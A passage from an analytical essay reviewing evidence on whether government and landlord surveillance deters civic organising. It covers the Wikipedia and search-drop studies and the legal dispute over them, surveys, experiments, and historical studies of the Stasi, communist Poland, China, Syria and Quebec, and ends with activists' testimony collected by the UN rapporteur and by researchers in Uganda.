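None of the documents in these cases traces a path from metadata to a civic group and then to a criminal charge. Such cases may be rare, or they may seldom become public. Privacy International's *Protest surveillance into court* found that prosecutors in Europe, Asia, Africa and the Americas use information from protest surveillance as evidence, often without disclosing how the authorities collected it.

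A case in Texas shows how location searches can be left out of police reports. Roy Boyd, the sheriff of Goliad County, told the Texas Observer that an analyst had used Webloc while his officers were looking for a driver suspected of carrying undocumented migrants. The software found six phones that had been at both an immigration checkpoint and a shop named on a receipt. The incident report mentions help from a federal analyst but not Webloc. The Observer also contacted 80 public defenders' offices and a network of more than 60 immigration lawyers, and none could point to a court record that mentioned Tangles. A lawyer from the American Civil Liberties Union concluded that the technology was either a "massive waste of taxpayer money" or something the police were hiding from judges and defendants. If they are hiding it, an organiser could stand trial without learning that the investigation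 began with a search for phones at a meeting.

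## Experiments and surveys on whether surveillance changes individual behaviour

A chilling effect depends on what people believe about surveillance, so researchers look for changes in behaviour when those beliefs change.

Changes in behaviour caused by surveillance are hard to see because people who stay away leave no record. Of the 60 adults in the tenants' building, 48 have not joined the group. Some don't mind the rent increase, some work on Tuesday evenings, and some may be afraid that the landlord will find out, but the group's chat doesn't show who stayed away for which reason. Asking them may not help. The most frightened have good reason not to answer, others may claim to be afraid because it sounds better than indifference, and people who say they would avoid a watched meeting may still come when a friend knocks on the door.

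A natural experiment compares what people did before and after an outside event, such as the Snowden disclosures of June 2013. It records real behaviour, but other events in the same months may also have affected that behaviour. In a randomised study, researchers remind a randomly chosen group of participants about surveillance, so a consistent difference between them and the other participants should be due to the reminder. But the reminders are mild, most of these studies ask about comfort or intentions rather than measuring behaviour, and people who are very worried about surveillance are unlikely to volunteer.

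### Reading about terrorism on Wikipedia

In *Chilling Effects*, the legal scholar Jonathon Penney (2016) counted views of 48 English-language Wikipedia articles before and after June 2013. The topics, such as "dirty bomb" and "suicide attack", came from a list of terrorism-related terms that the US Department of Homeland Security used to monitor social media. The articles, which were legal to read, received 81 million views between January 2012 and August 2014.

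Average monthly views fell by 19% after the disclosures, from about 2.8 million to 2.2 million. An average cannot distinguish a sudden drop from a gradual decline, so Penney fitted one straight line to the months before June 2013 and another to the months after:

views = *a* + *b* × month + *c* × after + *d* × months since the break

"After" is 0 before June 2013 and 1 from then on. The number *b* is the monthly growth before the disclosures, *c* is the sudden change when they appeared, and *d* is the change in monthly growth afterwards. Penney left out the article on Hamas, whose views soared during two conflicts in Gaza. For the other 47 articles, *b* was 41,421, *c* was −693,617 and *d* was −67,513. Views therefore dropped at once by 24% of May's total. They had been rising by about 41,000 a month before the disclosures, and fell by about 26,000 a month afterwards.

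Views of English Wikipedia as a whole also fell by about 15% that June, so fear cannot explain all of the drop. Penney therefore compared the 30 most sensitive articles with articles on related but less worrying subjects. Views of the sensitive articles fell by about 25%. Views of articles about domestic security agencies fell by about 7%, and views of those about infrastructure, such as bridges, fell by about 2%, but neither change was statistically significant.

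A panel of 415 internet users had rated the topics for sensitivity. They were also asked how likely they would be to avoid a topic if they knew the government was monitoring people online, and their average answer was 2.62 on a scale from 1 (very unlikely) to 5 (very likely). That is slightly below the midpoint, so the typical panel member did not expect to avoid these topics. A minority who avoided them could still account for a noticeable fall in views.

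*The chilling effect of surveillance on Wikipedia readers* (2017), a review in Wikipedia's newspaper, The Signpost, praised the careful statistics but noted that the data covered only desktop computers, which many readers were abandoning for phones. The shift to phones is unlikely to explain the whole effect, because it should have reduced views of the comparison articles too.

### The dispute in court

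The Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, used Penney's findings in a lawsuit against the NSA, and the government hired the statistician Alan J. Salzberg to examine them. In *Declaration of Dr. Alan J. Salzberg*, Salzberg (2019) pointed out that 35 of the 48 articles had their highest monthly views before May 2013, and only two peaked in May. Total views excluding the Hamas article peaked in April, the month of the Boston Marathon bombing, when many people looked up ammonium nitrate because of reports that the bombers had used it.

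Salzberg also moved the break in Penney's model to April or May and still found a statistically significant reversal. Views of these articles tended to fall in summer, and six of the 15 months after the disclosures were summer months, compared with three of the 17 before. The comparison articles had followed different trends even before June 2013, so they were a poor guide to what would have happened without the disclosures.

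Penney replied in *Reply Declaration of Jonathon Penney* (2019) that individual articles fluctuate too much to show an overall pattern. Penney then tested four possible dates for the break by repeatedly leaving out one data point and checking how well the model predicted it. June gave better predictions than March, April and May in 46 of 48 tests. For the 23 most sensitive articles, June gave the best predictions in every test, even with "ammonium nitrate" and "jihad" excluded. Salzberg responded in *Second Declaration of Dr. Alan J. Salzberg* (2019) that the fall had begun in May, so an event in June could not have caused it.

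That reply is not decisive, since a fall that began in May could have steepened in June because of the disclosures. But Penney's test shows only that June was the best fit for a single break among the four dates tested. It doesn't rule out a combination of a spike in April, an ordinary summer dip and some chilling effect. The comparison articles make some chilling effect likely, but its size is uncertain.

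The evidence that the drop in views lasted is weaker. Salzberg found that from 2015 to 2018 views were often as high as before the disclosures. Penney objected that the later figures included people reading on phones, but Salzberg maintained that, corrected for this, views were still close to their earlier level. Wikimedia's lawsuit against the NSA ended in February 2023, when the Supreme Court declined to hear its appeal, according to the ACLU's *Wikimedia v. NSA*.

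The Hamas article had about 72,000 views in a typical month but more than 1.2 million in July 2014, a year after the disclosures, when Israel and Hamas were at war. Penney suggests that people's desire to learn about the conflict overrode their worries about surveillance, or that the conflict attracted readers who were less worried to begin with. If the first explanation is right, tenants fighting a large rent increase may be harder to deter than people idly curious about dirty bombs.

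### Search terms

Marthews and Tucker (2014), in *Government Surveillance and Internet Search Behavior*, used Google data from the same period to track searches for 282 terms in eleven countries. According to the website Priceonomics, the list included terms from the Department of Homeland Security and relatively neutral ones for comparison. In the United States, searches for the sensitive terms fell by about 5%.

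Americans did not cut back on personally embarrassing searches, such as "escorts", although users in other countries did. This makes surveillance a more convincing explanation for the American result, because a general loss of interest in Google would have reduced both kinds of search.

The effect was small, however. *Who's afraid of the NSA?* (2014), a post on the statistics blog StatsChat, called it "a wild exaggeration" to claim that Americans had stopped searching for forbidden words. The effect may also have been brief, since searches returned to normal after a few months, according to Techdirt's *The Chilling Effect Of Mass Surveillance Quantified*.

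Some of the missing searches may have moved to other search engines. Rosso and colleagues (2020) found that traffic to DuckDuckGo, a privacy-focused search engine, rose strongly from June 2013. Switching services is much less serious for a civic group than members going silent, because a tenant who moves to a safer app is still a member.

### Randomised reminders

Elizabeth Stoycheff's 2016 experiment is probably the best-known randomised study of political speech under surveillance. Some of the American participants read a reminder of NSA monitoring before they saw a fictional Facebook post about US air strikes against Islamic State. All participants then rated how willing they would be to comment. The reminder reduced willingness among those who believed they held a minority opinion and also considered surveillance justified. The experiment measured what participants said they would do,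 not whether they actually commented.

Later experiments had mixed results, which *Dataveillance inhibits legitimate communication* (Festic, Büchi and colleagues, 2026) summarises before presenting its own. In a 2023 experiment with 540 Americans, Stoycheff found that notices about tracking cookies and content moderation both provoked negative feelings, but only the cookie notices inhibited people. Strycharz and Segijn (2024) found that the effect depended on how a company collected the data, and was more common in the United States than in the Netherlands. In a study of 500 Austrian students, most of them women, Stubenvoll and Binder (2024) taught some of the students about data collection or how to protect their privacy. Neither kind of lesson had a significant effect on the students' behaviour.

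Festic and colleagues ran a larger and longer test. They sent Swiss internet users 19 prompts over six weeks in 2023, each with a notification and a short news article on a sensitive topic. At every prompt, each person had a 70% chance of getting a version that mentioned the collection and use of personal data. For example, the ordinary version of one article was about an abortion ban in some US states, while the surveillance version described women deleting period-tracking apps because they feared someone could use the data against them. Participants thought the study was about reading news online.

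The researchers analysed 827 people, comparing each person's answers after surveillance articles with the same person's answers after ordinary ones. They measured three things:

- Opinions: participants rated how comfortable they would feel sharing their view of the topic online. Surveillance articles lowered this by 0.17 on a five-point scale.
- Searching: participants could look up something sensitive and paste in a link to it. Surveillance articles multiplied the odds of doing so by 0.87.
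- Disclosure: participants could answer a personal question, such as whether they had had a Covid vaccination, or reply that they weren't comfortable answering. Surveillance articles multiplied the odds of answering by 0.77.

The odds of an action are the chance that someone does it divided by the chance that they don't. Whatever a participant's initial chance of searching or answering, these results correspond to a drop of at most about 3.5 percentage points for searching and about 6.5 for answering. These results are more useful here than the others because they record what people did or declined to do, though only within the study.

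The effect on people's willingness to share opinions varied, probably ranging from a drop of 0.50 to a rise of 0.17 for most people. The researchers saw rare cases of a "warming effect", in which people became more willing to share them after reading about surveillance. Women, older people and those with less education were already less comfortable sharing opinions and searching, but the researchers found no consistent evidence that the articles affected them more.

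In general, people felt about as closely watched after reading surveillance articles (an average of 3.77 on a five-point scale) as after reading ordinary ones (3.69). The larger change in comfort may therefore reflect the specific dangers in the articles, such as a period-tracking app exposing someone. If so, a story about a landlord who used location data to find organisers might deter tenants more than a general warning that apps collect data.

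The effect showed little sign of building up. People who had received more surveillance articles were slightly less comfortable searching, but not significantly less comfortable sharing opinions or disclosing information. However, most participants received a similar number, around 13 of the 19, which makes a cumulative effect hard to detect. Over the six weeks, comfort with sharing opinions rose by about 0.23 on average, more than a single surveillance article reduced it. Participants may have been getting used to the topics or to the study itself.

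### How many people change what they do

Page views and search counts do not measure the share of people who changed their behaviour. A 5% fall in total sensitive searches, for example, could mean that a third of users made 15% fewer or that a twentieth of users stopped altogether.

Surveys can estimate the share of people who changed their behaviour, provided that respondents remember and report it accurately. An article carried by Strategic Study India (2016) describes a survey in which about 87% of American adults had heard of the Snowden disclosures. *We Are Living in a Chilling New Era* (Penney, 2025), the introduction to a book on chilling effects, reports the results of a survey of more than 2,200 American social media users. That survey followed the Cambridge Analytica scandal of 2018, in which a political consulting firm had harvested data from some 87 million Facebook profiles.

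| Event | Change that people reported | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Snowden disclosures (people who had heard of them) | Changed internet or phone habits | About a third |
| | Avoided certain terms online | 13% |
| | Talked more in person instead of by phone | 14% |
| Cambridge Analytica scandal (social media users) | Changed behaviour on Facebook | 42% |
| | Posted less on Facebook | 19% |
| | Deleted or deactivated their Facebook account | 10% |

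In the second survey, 79% of users were at least somewhat concerned about the privacy of their information on social media, far more than left Facebook. In a 2020 Swiss survey of 1,202 internet users, between 20% and 45% reported holding back, depending on the activity.

For a small group, the most interesting figure is the 14% who talked more in person. This reduced the records of their contacts, which is a sensible response to metadata collection. It need not weaken a group whose members live near each other, but members in different towns might speak less often or lose touch.

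### Conformity as well as silence

Penney argues in a 2025 book that surveillance does more than silence people. Those who feel watched also adjust what they say and do to fit what they think others expect, often without noticing. Penney attributes this to the safety people get from belonging to a group, which they risk losing if they break its norms.

The theory has four factors whose effects add up: observation, uncertainty about the rules, personal threats, and the power of whoever is watching. A landlord with the tenants' call records might combine all four. The landlord can see who talks to whom, has never said what tenants could lose their leases for, knows them by name, and decides whether they can stay.

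One of Penney's cases shows how much stronger the effect of a personal threat is than that of a reminder in an experiment. In August 2020, dozens of New York police officers surrounded the apartment of Derrick Ingram, a Black Lives Matter activist, after using facial recognition in their investigation. The authorities later dropped the charges, but Ingram has still toned down his campaigning and withdrawn from social events. This is one person's experience, though, and the officers outside his door may have frightened him far more than the facial recognition did.

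The Wikipedia study offers some support for the theory. Penney argued in 2016 that fear of prosecution was unlikely to explain the fall in views, because there was little sign of anyone being prosecuted for reading Wikipedia. Readers may instead have worried about seeming suspicious. Stoycheff's first experiment also fits the theory, since the reminder discouraged people who thought most others disagreed with them.

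People also hide minority opinions for reasons other than surveillance. In a 2014 survey of 1,801 American adults, people were more willing to discuss the NSA disclosures in person than on social media, but those who thought they were in the minority were less willing to discuss them in either setting. They may have wanted to avoid an argument.

Conformity could even help a group to grow. A resident who wants to fit in would stay out of the rent campaign if five of the building's 60 adults supported it, but would join if 50 did. Penney also argues that conformity can encourage extreme behaviour when a person's own group expects it. This makes the theory hard to refute, because silence, obedience and militancy could all count as conformity. A fair test would have to establish which group's expectations matter to participants before reminding them of surveillance.

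### Small, brief or confined to speech

Judges have been among the most influential sceptics of chilling effects from government surveillance. In *Clapper v. Amnesty International* (2013), the US Supreme Court dismissed claims about them as "self-inflicted injuries". Some legal scholars expect any such effects to be temporary because internet users quickly get used to new conditions. Research on the "privacy paradox" finds that people who say they value privacy often give away personal information.

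Penney replied in 2016 that the fall in Wikipedia views was an example of people acting on their concerns. Catherine Tucker, who co-wrote the search study, also concludes in *The impact of online surveillance on behavior* that digital surveillance has a "meaningful chilling effect" on searches, Wikipedia use and the expression of controversial opinions.

The claim that surveillance affects only speech looks weak, because reading articles and looking things up both became less common. But people do both alone and online, so the sceptics could reasonably answer that nobody has shown an effect on organising.

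The dispute about size is harder to settle. Festic and colleagues believe their experiment underestimates the effect because everyone in it was already living with surveillance and the articles added only a little more. All 33 participants in follow-up discussions reported holding back online, and some thought they did so more in daily life than in the study because they trusted the university. But these are self-reports, and the same facts allow the opposite reading. People who have lived with surveillance for years and still post, search and answer personal questions may have largely adapted to it.

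Small losses could still add up for a group. If a potential volunteer has to look up the campaign, join the chat, come to a meeting and volunteer for a task, and fear of surveillance deters 5% of people at each step, the group would lose about 19% of its potential volunteers (1 − 0.95⁴). If each step lost 10%, it would lose about 34%. The real losses would probably be smaller, because people who take the first step are likely to be bolder than average.

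People who doubt that surveillance changes behaviour might cite a study of a German law against online hate speech, which put pressure on social media companies to remove illegal posts. Maaß and colleagues (2024) compared more than seven million comments on ten public Facebook pages before and after the law took effect. The share of deleted comments rose slightly for two months, but the number and tone of comments showed no other sign of self-censorship. This is good evidence about behaviour, but the law regulated what people wrote and did not introduce surveillance of their contacts.

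The other law was Hong Kong's national security law, under which penalties for dissent can be severe. Mak and colleagues (2024) surveyed 504 residents twice and found no direct chilling effect on what they expressed on Facebook. Opponents of the government were more afraid of the law, but their fear led them to manage their privacy more carefully, which was associated with more political engagement. This suggests that frightened people may stay politically active if they have some way to protect themselves. However, residents who were too afraid to discuss politics may also have been too afraid to answer a survey about it.

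### Joining a group, attending a meeting and being added to a chat

None of these studies counted how many people joined a group or went to a meeting. The Hong Kong study came closest by measuring political engagement, but only on Facebook.

The studies also provide little evidence about metadata in particular. The disclosures of June 2013 covered both the collection of phone records and PRISM, a programme that gave the NSA access to emails and other content, so the studies of Wikipedia and Google cannot separate people's reactions to the two. Festic and colleagues studied reactions to the automated collection and analysis of data, but did not compare them with reactions to a human reader. None of the experiments compared participants who were told that an observer could see only whom they contacted with participants who were told that the observer could also read their messages. Many people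 might find it much less alarming to have only their contacts observed, even though this is enough to reveal a group.

The chilling effect could be stronger or weaker for attending a meeting than for reading an article. It could be stronger because somebody who goes to the church hall may expose the other eleven tenants as well and cannot undo it, whereas a reader risks only their own privacy and can close the page. It could be weaker because the tenants share a grievance and have a friend who will notice if they don't come, whereas nobody urges a stranger to read about dirty bombs. Models of collective action suggest that such ties can keep people involved when strangers would drop out.

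Being added to a chat may involve no decision at all. One neighbour adds another, and the new contact is on record before the person added has thought about it. Surveillance can then affect only what the new member does next. Everyone in the chat would see the new member leave, so a worried tenant may prefer to stay and say nothing. The chat could keep all its members while fewer and fewer of them offer to do anything, and a count of members would not show the decline.

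## Comparisons of protest and trust across places and periods

Researchers compare whole places, or the same place at different times, to learn whether people organise less when they are closely watched, because experiments on individuals cannot show this for a whole town. These comparisons are difficult mainly because governments watch most closely where they expect trouble. If a landlord with twenty buildings put cameras in the five where tenants complained most, a simple comparison would make it look as if cameras cause complaints.

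The usual remedy is to look for places where surveillance differed for reasons unrelated to how discontented people were, such as which side of an administrative border they lived on or when the government installed the equipment.

### Informers in East Germany

The Stasi, East Germany's secret police, relied on ordinary citizens who kept their jobs and secretly reported on friends, neighbours and colleagues. In the 1980s it had about 142,000 of these informers, nearly 1% of the population. *The Long-Term Costs of Government Surveillance* (Lichter, Löffler and Siegloch, 2019) uses the surviving files to study whether the informers did lasting damage.

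The study compares neighbouring East German counties on opposite sides of district borders. The central leadership set almost all policy, but each of the Stasi's district offices decided for itself how to watch its territory, and some recruited far more informers than others. Two neighbouring counties in different districts could therefore be much alike except in their number of informers. Because a county's own recruitment might still have reflected local unrest, the researchers used only the part of its informer density that they could predict from the rest of its district.

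The outcomes came from a household survey that has included East Germans since June 1990. The researchers assigned people to the county where they lived in 1989, even if they later moved away.

The average county had 3.8 active informers per 1,000 people, with a standard deviation (a typical difference from the average) of 1.4, or 70 informers in a county of 50,000. An increase of this size reduced trust in strangers, which the survey measured in 2003 and 2008, by about 0.1 standard deviations, enough to move somebody from the middle of the population to about the 46th percentile. The effect on political interest was larger, equivalent to a move to about the 40th percentile. People were also less politically active and 4.5 percentage points less likely to intend to vote.

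Across all counties, people in those with more informers trusted strangers slightly more, so a simple comparison would have given the wrong answer about trust. One explanation is that the Stasi concentrated on places where people already cooperated well. Because the result depends heavily on the border design, Lichter and colleagues checked whether the paired counties had been alike before the Stasi existed. They found no relation between later informer density and voter turnout, unemployment or religion in the 1920s and 1930s. Adjusting for political arrests barely changed the results, which suggests that the informers, rather than the arrests, did the damage.

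The losses in political interest and activity were already present in the first three years after reunification. The researchers take this as evidence that the harm happened under the regime, not when people later learned how many informers there had been.

Metadata analysis might not damage trust between friends as the suspicion of informers does, because somebody who learns that the police searched a database of calls has a reason to distrust phone companies rather than friends. The tenants could go on trusting one another, provided that nobody used the call records to choose one of them as an informer.

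### The protests of 1989

The East German government collapsed despite its many informers. Lichter and colleagues note that dissent resurfaced in the late 1970s and grew throughout the 1980s. The mass demonstrations in Leipzig and the fall of the Berlin Wall followed in the autumn of 1989. Protesters then occupied Stasi offices around the country, preserving much of the information the study relies on.

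Low trust and mass protest can coexist, because the survey measured the attitudes of the whole population, whereas an opposition group needs only a few people who trust one another. A historian quoted by Lichter and colleagues wrote that knowing the Stasi was watching prevented independent discussion "in all but the smallest groups". If the smallest groups were indeed an exception, small circles of friends could keep talking for years, and crowds could form later, once people saw how many others were turning out.

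The 1989 protests in East Germany show that opposition is possible under dense surveillance, but they are much weaker evidence that surveillance makes no difference. The previous nationwide uprising was in June 1953, and nobody knows how many groups gave up in between or how much sooner the protests would have come with fewer informers. The regime's other problems may also have mattered more than anything the Stasi did.

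### A correction to the Polish evidence

Hager and Krakowski's finding that secret police officers provoked protests in communist Poland is some of the best historical evidence for backlash, but part of it has not held up. The police might have gone where they expected protests, so the researchers looked for a source of surveillance unrelated to unrest and found one in the Catholic clergy. The Church sent priests to communities, often to replace one who had retired, and the secret police recruited some of them as spies. A community that happened to receive a corruptible priest was watched more closely.

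In the original analysis, these communities protested more and engaged in less sabotage. In a 2024 correction, Hager and Krakowski reported that they had included their control variables in only one of the calculation's two stages. After they fixed this, the estimated effect on protest fell by three-quarters and was no longer statistically significant, although the reduction in sabotage remained. They note that the corrected test covers only 216 communities, too few to detect a modest effect reliably, and that their other analyses still link surveillance with protest. But the analysis using the priests was their best answer to the objection that protests had attracted the police, so the case for backlash is now considerably weaker.

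Their interviews and archives suggest one way mistrust might encourage protest. Anybody could be an informer, so people had a reason to prove that they were not. One dissident whom others suspected of spying went on a public hunger strike. A search of phone records would put less of this pressure on the tenants.

### Digital surveillance in Chinese counties

Xu's study of China tests the theory that better information leads dictators to arrest radicals instead of buying off moderates. It concerns the Golden Shield Project, a national police system that the government introduced in phases. The first phase connected population databases to identity-card scanners in hotels, internet cafés and stations, and also searched websites for keywords. If someone on the police's close-monitoring list books a ticket to Beijing, the system alerts local officers, who can stop the journey. The second phase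 added street cameras.

Xu used a method called difference-in-differences, comparing changes over time in places that received the system early with changes in places that received it later. The method assumes that the two groups would otherwise have followed similar paths. About 40 prefectures, each a city with its surrounding counties, had finished the first phase by 2005. Spending on police and courts then rose by 11.6% more in their counties than elsewhere. A second method, which adjusted for each county's spending in the previous year, gave a difference of 3.6%, and Xu treats the two figures as upper and lower bounds. Spending on welfare and agriculture grew more slowly in the counties with the system.

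To study the cameras, Xu used 660 pilot counties and districts that completed their systems in three waves between 2008 and 2012. The number of political prisoners there rose by about 0.1 per county per year relative to other counties. That is large compared with the average of 0.13, but it amounts to about one extra known prisoner every ten years in a county of about 500,000 people. The figures come from a database of people in detention or prison, so they leave out anyone the police only threatened or stopped from boarding a train.

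By 2017, the pilot counties no longer had more political prisoners than other counties. Xu suggests that local governments may have already arrested most dissidents, or that people may have learned to hide. The first would mean that opposition groups had largely lost, and the second that they had adapted, but we can't tell from the data which happened. Other counties may also have installed similar cameras by then, since the government intended the pilots as demonstrations.

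### Facial recognition and unrest

In *AI-tocracy*, Beraja, Kao and colleagues (2023) studied whether unrest leads Chinese police to buy facial recognition software and whether the software reduces later unrest. They matched police contracts with 9,267 protests, demands and threats from 2014 to 2020, taken from an automated database of news reports.

One standard deviation more unrest in a prefecture led the police to buy about 0.2 standard deviations more facial recognition software in the next quarter. Prefectures with a lot of the software therefore tended to have a history of unrest, so simply comparing them with quieter places would have been misleading.

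To get round this, Beraja and colleagues used the weather, which affects whether people gather but is outside the police's control. When unrest broke out somewhere in China, local weather such as thunder and rain helped to predict which other prefectures would have unrest on the same day. The researchers then examined whether favourable weather had less effect on unrest where the police already had more facial recognition.

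In a prefecture with an average amount of the software, an increase of one standard deviation in favourable weather raised unrest by about 0.92 standard deviations. Where the police had one standard deviation more of the software, the same increase raised unrest by about 0.69 standard deviations, a quarter less. High-resolution cameras alone did not reduce the effect of the weather, but cameras and software together cut it by more than half.

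Facial recognition bought by hospitals, schools and other public bodies made no significant difference. This counts against the idea that places with modern, competent governments are simply calmer. But the police chose where to buy their software, and they may have introduced other measures there at the same time.

Departments that bought the software later hired fewer officers, and a larger share of the new recruits had desk jobs. But they still needed people. *Preventing Collective Action Through Digital Surveillance* (2026), from the Population Studies and Training Center, describes Han Zhang's theory of a "two-layer panopticon", in which information prevents a protest only if local police or neighbourhood officials act on it.

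Neither Chinese study isolates metadata. Beraja and colleagues measured facial recognition. Xu's first phase included travel and hotel records, which resemble location metadata, but also keyword searches of what people wrote. A conference paper from August 2026, *Limited Deterrence, Strong Preemption*, argues that research on surveillance and protest in authoritarian countries is inconsistent partly because it treats such different technologies as one thing. According to the paper, visible cameras make people restrain themselves or adjust where they go, while facial recognition lets the authorities target organisers before a protest grows. If this is right, metadata analysis should work more like facial recognition than like cameras, because it can identify organisers without anyone noticing.

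### Internet access and killings in Syria

A government that fears an uprising can cut off the internet, which makes organising harder, or leave it on and monitor people's communications. *Repression Technology* (Gohdes 2020) examines this choice in Syria's civil war and argues that leaving the internet on helps a government choose its victims. Gohdes used software to sort records of government killings into targeted ones, aimed at particular people, and untargeted ones. In early results, Gohdes (2014) reported that about one killing in four was targeted in provinces with full internet access, compared with fewer than one in ten in provinces with none.

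These are proportions, so they do not show that more targeted killings happened where the internet was on. Twenty targeted killings would be 25% of 80 deaths but 9% of 220. A CPH Tech Policy Brief on Gohdes's research reports that the government timed large shutdowns to coincide with violent offensives. Heavy shelling during an offensive would lower the share of killings that were targeted, even if surveillance had no effect.

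The same brief reports that digital surveillance mattered less where the government had people in the area, which fits Gohdes's explanation. But Gohdes measured internet access, not surveillance itself, so the results cannot show whether the authorities found their targets through metadata, the content of messages or confiscated phones.

### Quebec's protest law

In 2012, about 300,000 students in Quebec, Canada, went on strike against higher tuition fees. On 18 May, fourteen weeks into the strike, the provincial government passed Bill 78, which required anyone organising a demonstration of more than 50 people to give the police its route at least eight hours in advance or risk a heavy fine. Politicians discussed whether the fines could apply to people who used social media to spread information about illegal demonstrations.

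Marcoux and Lusseau (2013), in *The influence of repressive legislation*, compared Twitter messages about the strike before and after the law. They built two social graphs from who had addressed messages to whom, and scored each user's centrality based on how many messages they exchanged and how well connected their contacts were.

Among the 2,836 users who wrote about the strike in both periods, the average score fell after the law, and it fell most for the most influential student associations. Users also kept more of their outgoing messages within tight circles, possibly because they had become more careful about whom they wrote to. But the overall structure of the network remained the same. A few users still handled much of the traffic and connected many small, close groups, so news of demonstrations could still spread.

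The network did not shrink either. The study counted 105,005 tweets in the 96 days before the law and 89,589 in the 18 days after it, so the daily average more than quadrupled. Daily tweets had been rising before the law and fell afterwards, which might reflect deterrence or a campaign past its peak. Without a comparable strike elsewhere, the study cannot separate the two explanations. The comparison of individual users also leaves out everyone who stopped tweeting when the law passed, probably the people it frightened most.

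Bill 78 regulated protest but did not introduce surveillance, so the study is only indirect evidence about metadata analysis. It does show how easily such analysis can find leaders. Marcoux and Lusseau identified the most influential associations and individuals from the 100 highest centrality scores. The police could have done the same with public tweets, and the network's resilience would have done little to protect the people they identified.

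### Protests in the news and groups that never reach it

On this evidence, surveillance can make visible protest less common without ending it. In the facial recognition estimate, weather that favours protest still leads to unrest in a prefecture, but the effect is a quarter smaller. People also change how they protest. *When Visibility Becomes a Liability* (Çetinkaya and Lubrani, 2026), a January 2026 report on Turkey, Serbia and Georgia, describes protesters who hide their identities, manage their digital risks and organise in fragments. Participation has shifted according to how much risk people can tolerate, so a march could be as large as before and still have lost everyone with an insecure job or visa.

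These studies say much less about small groups, most of which would never appear in the data.

| Study | What it counted | When a group of twelve would appear |
|---|---|---|
| Lichter and colleagues, East Germany | Survey answers about trust and participation | Only through members who happened to be in the survey |
| Hager and Krakowski, Poland | Protests by the Solidarity trade union, and refusals to do voluntary Saturday work | If it joined in either |
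| Xu, China | Public spending and known political prisoners | If the authorities detained a member and somebody recorded it |
| Beraja and colleagues, China | Unrest in news reports | If a news outlet covered it |
| Gohdes, Syria | Killings by the government | If the government killed a member |
| Marcoux and Lusseau, Quebec | Tweets with the strike's hashtags | If members tweeted about the strike to one another |

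The news reports in Beraja and colleagues' study cover an average of no more than about ten events a year per prefecture, and a Chinese prefecture has roughly four million people. They must miss nearly all the meetings, petitions and quarrels with landlords. The weather method is also limited, because rain and thunder affect people gathering in a square but hardly affect a dozen tenants meeting in a flat.

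Prevention is even harder to observe. If the police or a landlord broke up a tenants' group in its second week, the data would show no protest, just as they would if the tenants had no grievances. A fall in reported protests therefore cannot show how many groups dissolved, went quiet or carried on out of sight.

A better test would follow small groups from before a surveillance system arrived until several years afterwards, and record which ones still met and whether they had gained members. It would have to include groups that had never done anything in public, and the researchers would need to keep the list of groups from the police.

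## Organisers' own accounts and the Minneapolis case

Interviews with organisers can reveal much that comparisons between places miss, such as why a tenants' group broke up in its second week, who stopped answering calls, and how many evenings the group spent on precautions. But organisers often don't know how the authorities found out about them. Researchers also mostly interview people who are still organising, because those who gave up after the first scare are hard to find.

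### Testimony from 84 states

The broadest collection of such accounts is probably *Pushed into the Shadows*, an April 2026 study by Gina Romero, Pete Fussey and Daragh Murray. Romero is the UN's independent expert, or special rapporteur, on freedom of assembly and association. According to Computer Weekly's *Chilling effects of surveillance threaten democracy, UN finds*, the study draws on testimony from 152 activists, human rights defenders and journalists in 84 states, all of whom had already been targets of digital surveillance. *On the State's Radar* (Ghosh, 2026) also lists public defenders among the people consulted.

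The study included fewer than two people per state and excluded groups that had never been watched. Starting with groups that had been watched is a sensible way to learn what they experience, but the study cannot show how common any of these experiences is.

Many of the accounts concern trust. *Constant Digital Monitoring Is Quieting Public Voices Worldwide* (Romero, 2026) describes people and organisations that limit contact with one another for fear of guilt by association. *The Quiet Erosion of Collective Action Under Digital Surveillance* (Romero, 2026) adds that family members and intimate partners may also keep their distance. Unlike the suspicion of informers, this fear can separate friends who still trust each other. A tenant might stop calling a neighbour only because the call would be logged.

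Movements also found it harder to recruit beyond what Romero calls "existing, high-trust circles", because they had split up their projects so that trouble in one would not spread to the rest. Some models of collective action predict the same pattern.

Precautions also cost money. Organisations travelled to hold sensitive meetings in person, and some paid salaries through cryptocurrency transfers. Small and rural associations struggled most with these expenses. Groups that withdrew from social media became less visible to donors, so they could lose income while their costs were rising. The tenants have no salaries to pay or donors to lose, so precautions would mainly take up their evenings.

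Some organisations deleted their websites and online archives to protect staff and contacts. Romero points out that this also destroys their institutional memory. If the tenants deleted their shared document after a scare, they would keep it from the landlord, but also from anyone who tried to organise the building five years later.

Other people left activism altogether, and participants reported depression, burnout and trauma. Digital surveillance was only part of the cause, since some had also experienced break-ins and anonymous calls from people who knew where they had been.

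Some groups carried on by changing what they did. The University of Padova Human Rights Centre's *UN Special Rapporteur Report*, a summary of Romero's companion report to the UN Human Rights Council, mentions groups softening demonstrations, dropping critical words from publicity and relabelling human rights work as neutral "aid". Such a group could pass all five parts of the survival test and still have given up some of what its members joined to do.

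The study contains little about metadata in particular. Its participants experienced facial recognition, spyware and infiltration as parts of one system, and changed their behaviour whether the surveillance was real or only suspected. Their accounts may accurately describe life as a target, but they cannot show which harms would remain if the authorities had only call and location records. In one finding that does concern metadata directly, Romero reports that governments and private bodies in some places have used labour and data-protection laws to obtain phone location data that revealed meetings with unions, journalists or human rights defenders.

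Research in Zimbabwe had similar results. In *‘I started seeing shadows everywhere’*, Stevens, Fussey and colleagues (2023) describe a variety of chilling effects there. But Fussey and Murray worked on both studies, so the agreement between the studies is not fully independent confirmation.

### Pipeline protesters in Uganda

Mbabazi and Jensen (2026), in *Information Security in Small-Scale Protests*, studied groups closer in size to the tenants'. Their members, many of them students, oppose the East African Crude Oil Pipeline, which is meant to carry Ugandan oil 1,443 kilometres to the Tanzanian coast. One of the researchers spent five weeks in Kampala in July and August 2024 and interviewed 13 people. Eleven were protesters, all of whom police had arrested at least once, and the other two gave protesters legal and practical support.

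About 20 people attend a typical protest in Kampala, often the same ones each time. In a large movement, the police tend to concentrate on apparent leaders, and everyone else has some safety in numbers. In Kampala, ordinary members were as visible as organisers. One participant recalled that, during an arrest, the police already had files with the protesters' names and knew which meetings they had attended and whom they had met.

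However, a group of 20 can keep a secret more easily than a crowd can. The protesters divide up information as follows:

1. A core of four to seven people meets in person, chooses the date and place, and shares out the tasks.
2. Existing members recruit in person. In one movement, each core member tries to bring in at least five people whom they can meet and vouch for.
3. The time and place usually go out the night before, mostly by WhatsApp, with each person telling the contacts on their own list.
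4. Journalists get their invitations at the last minute.

Someone the police arrest a week before a protest may therefore have little to reveal. The protesters also belong to three loosely connected student movements. If the police detain people from one, members of another plan the next protest.

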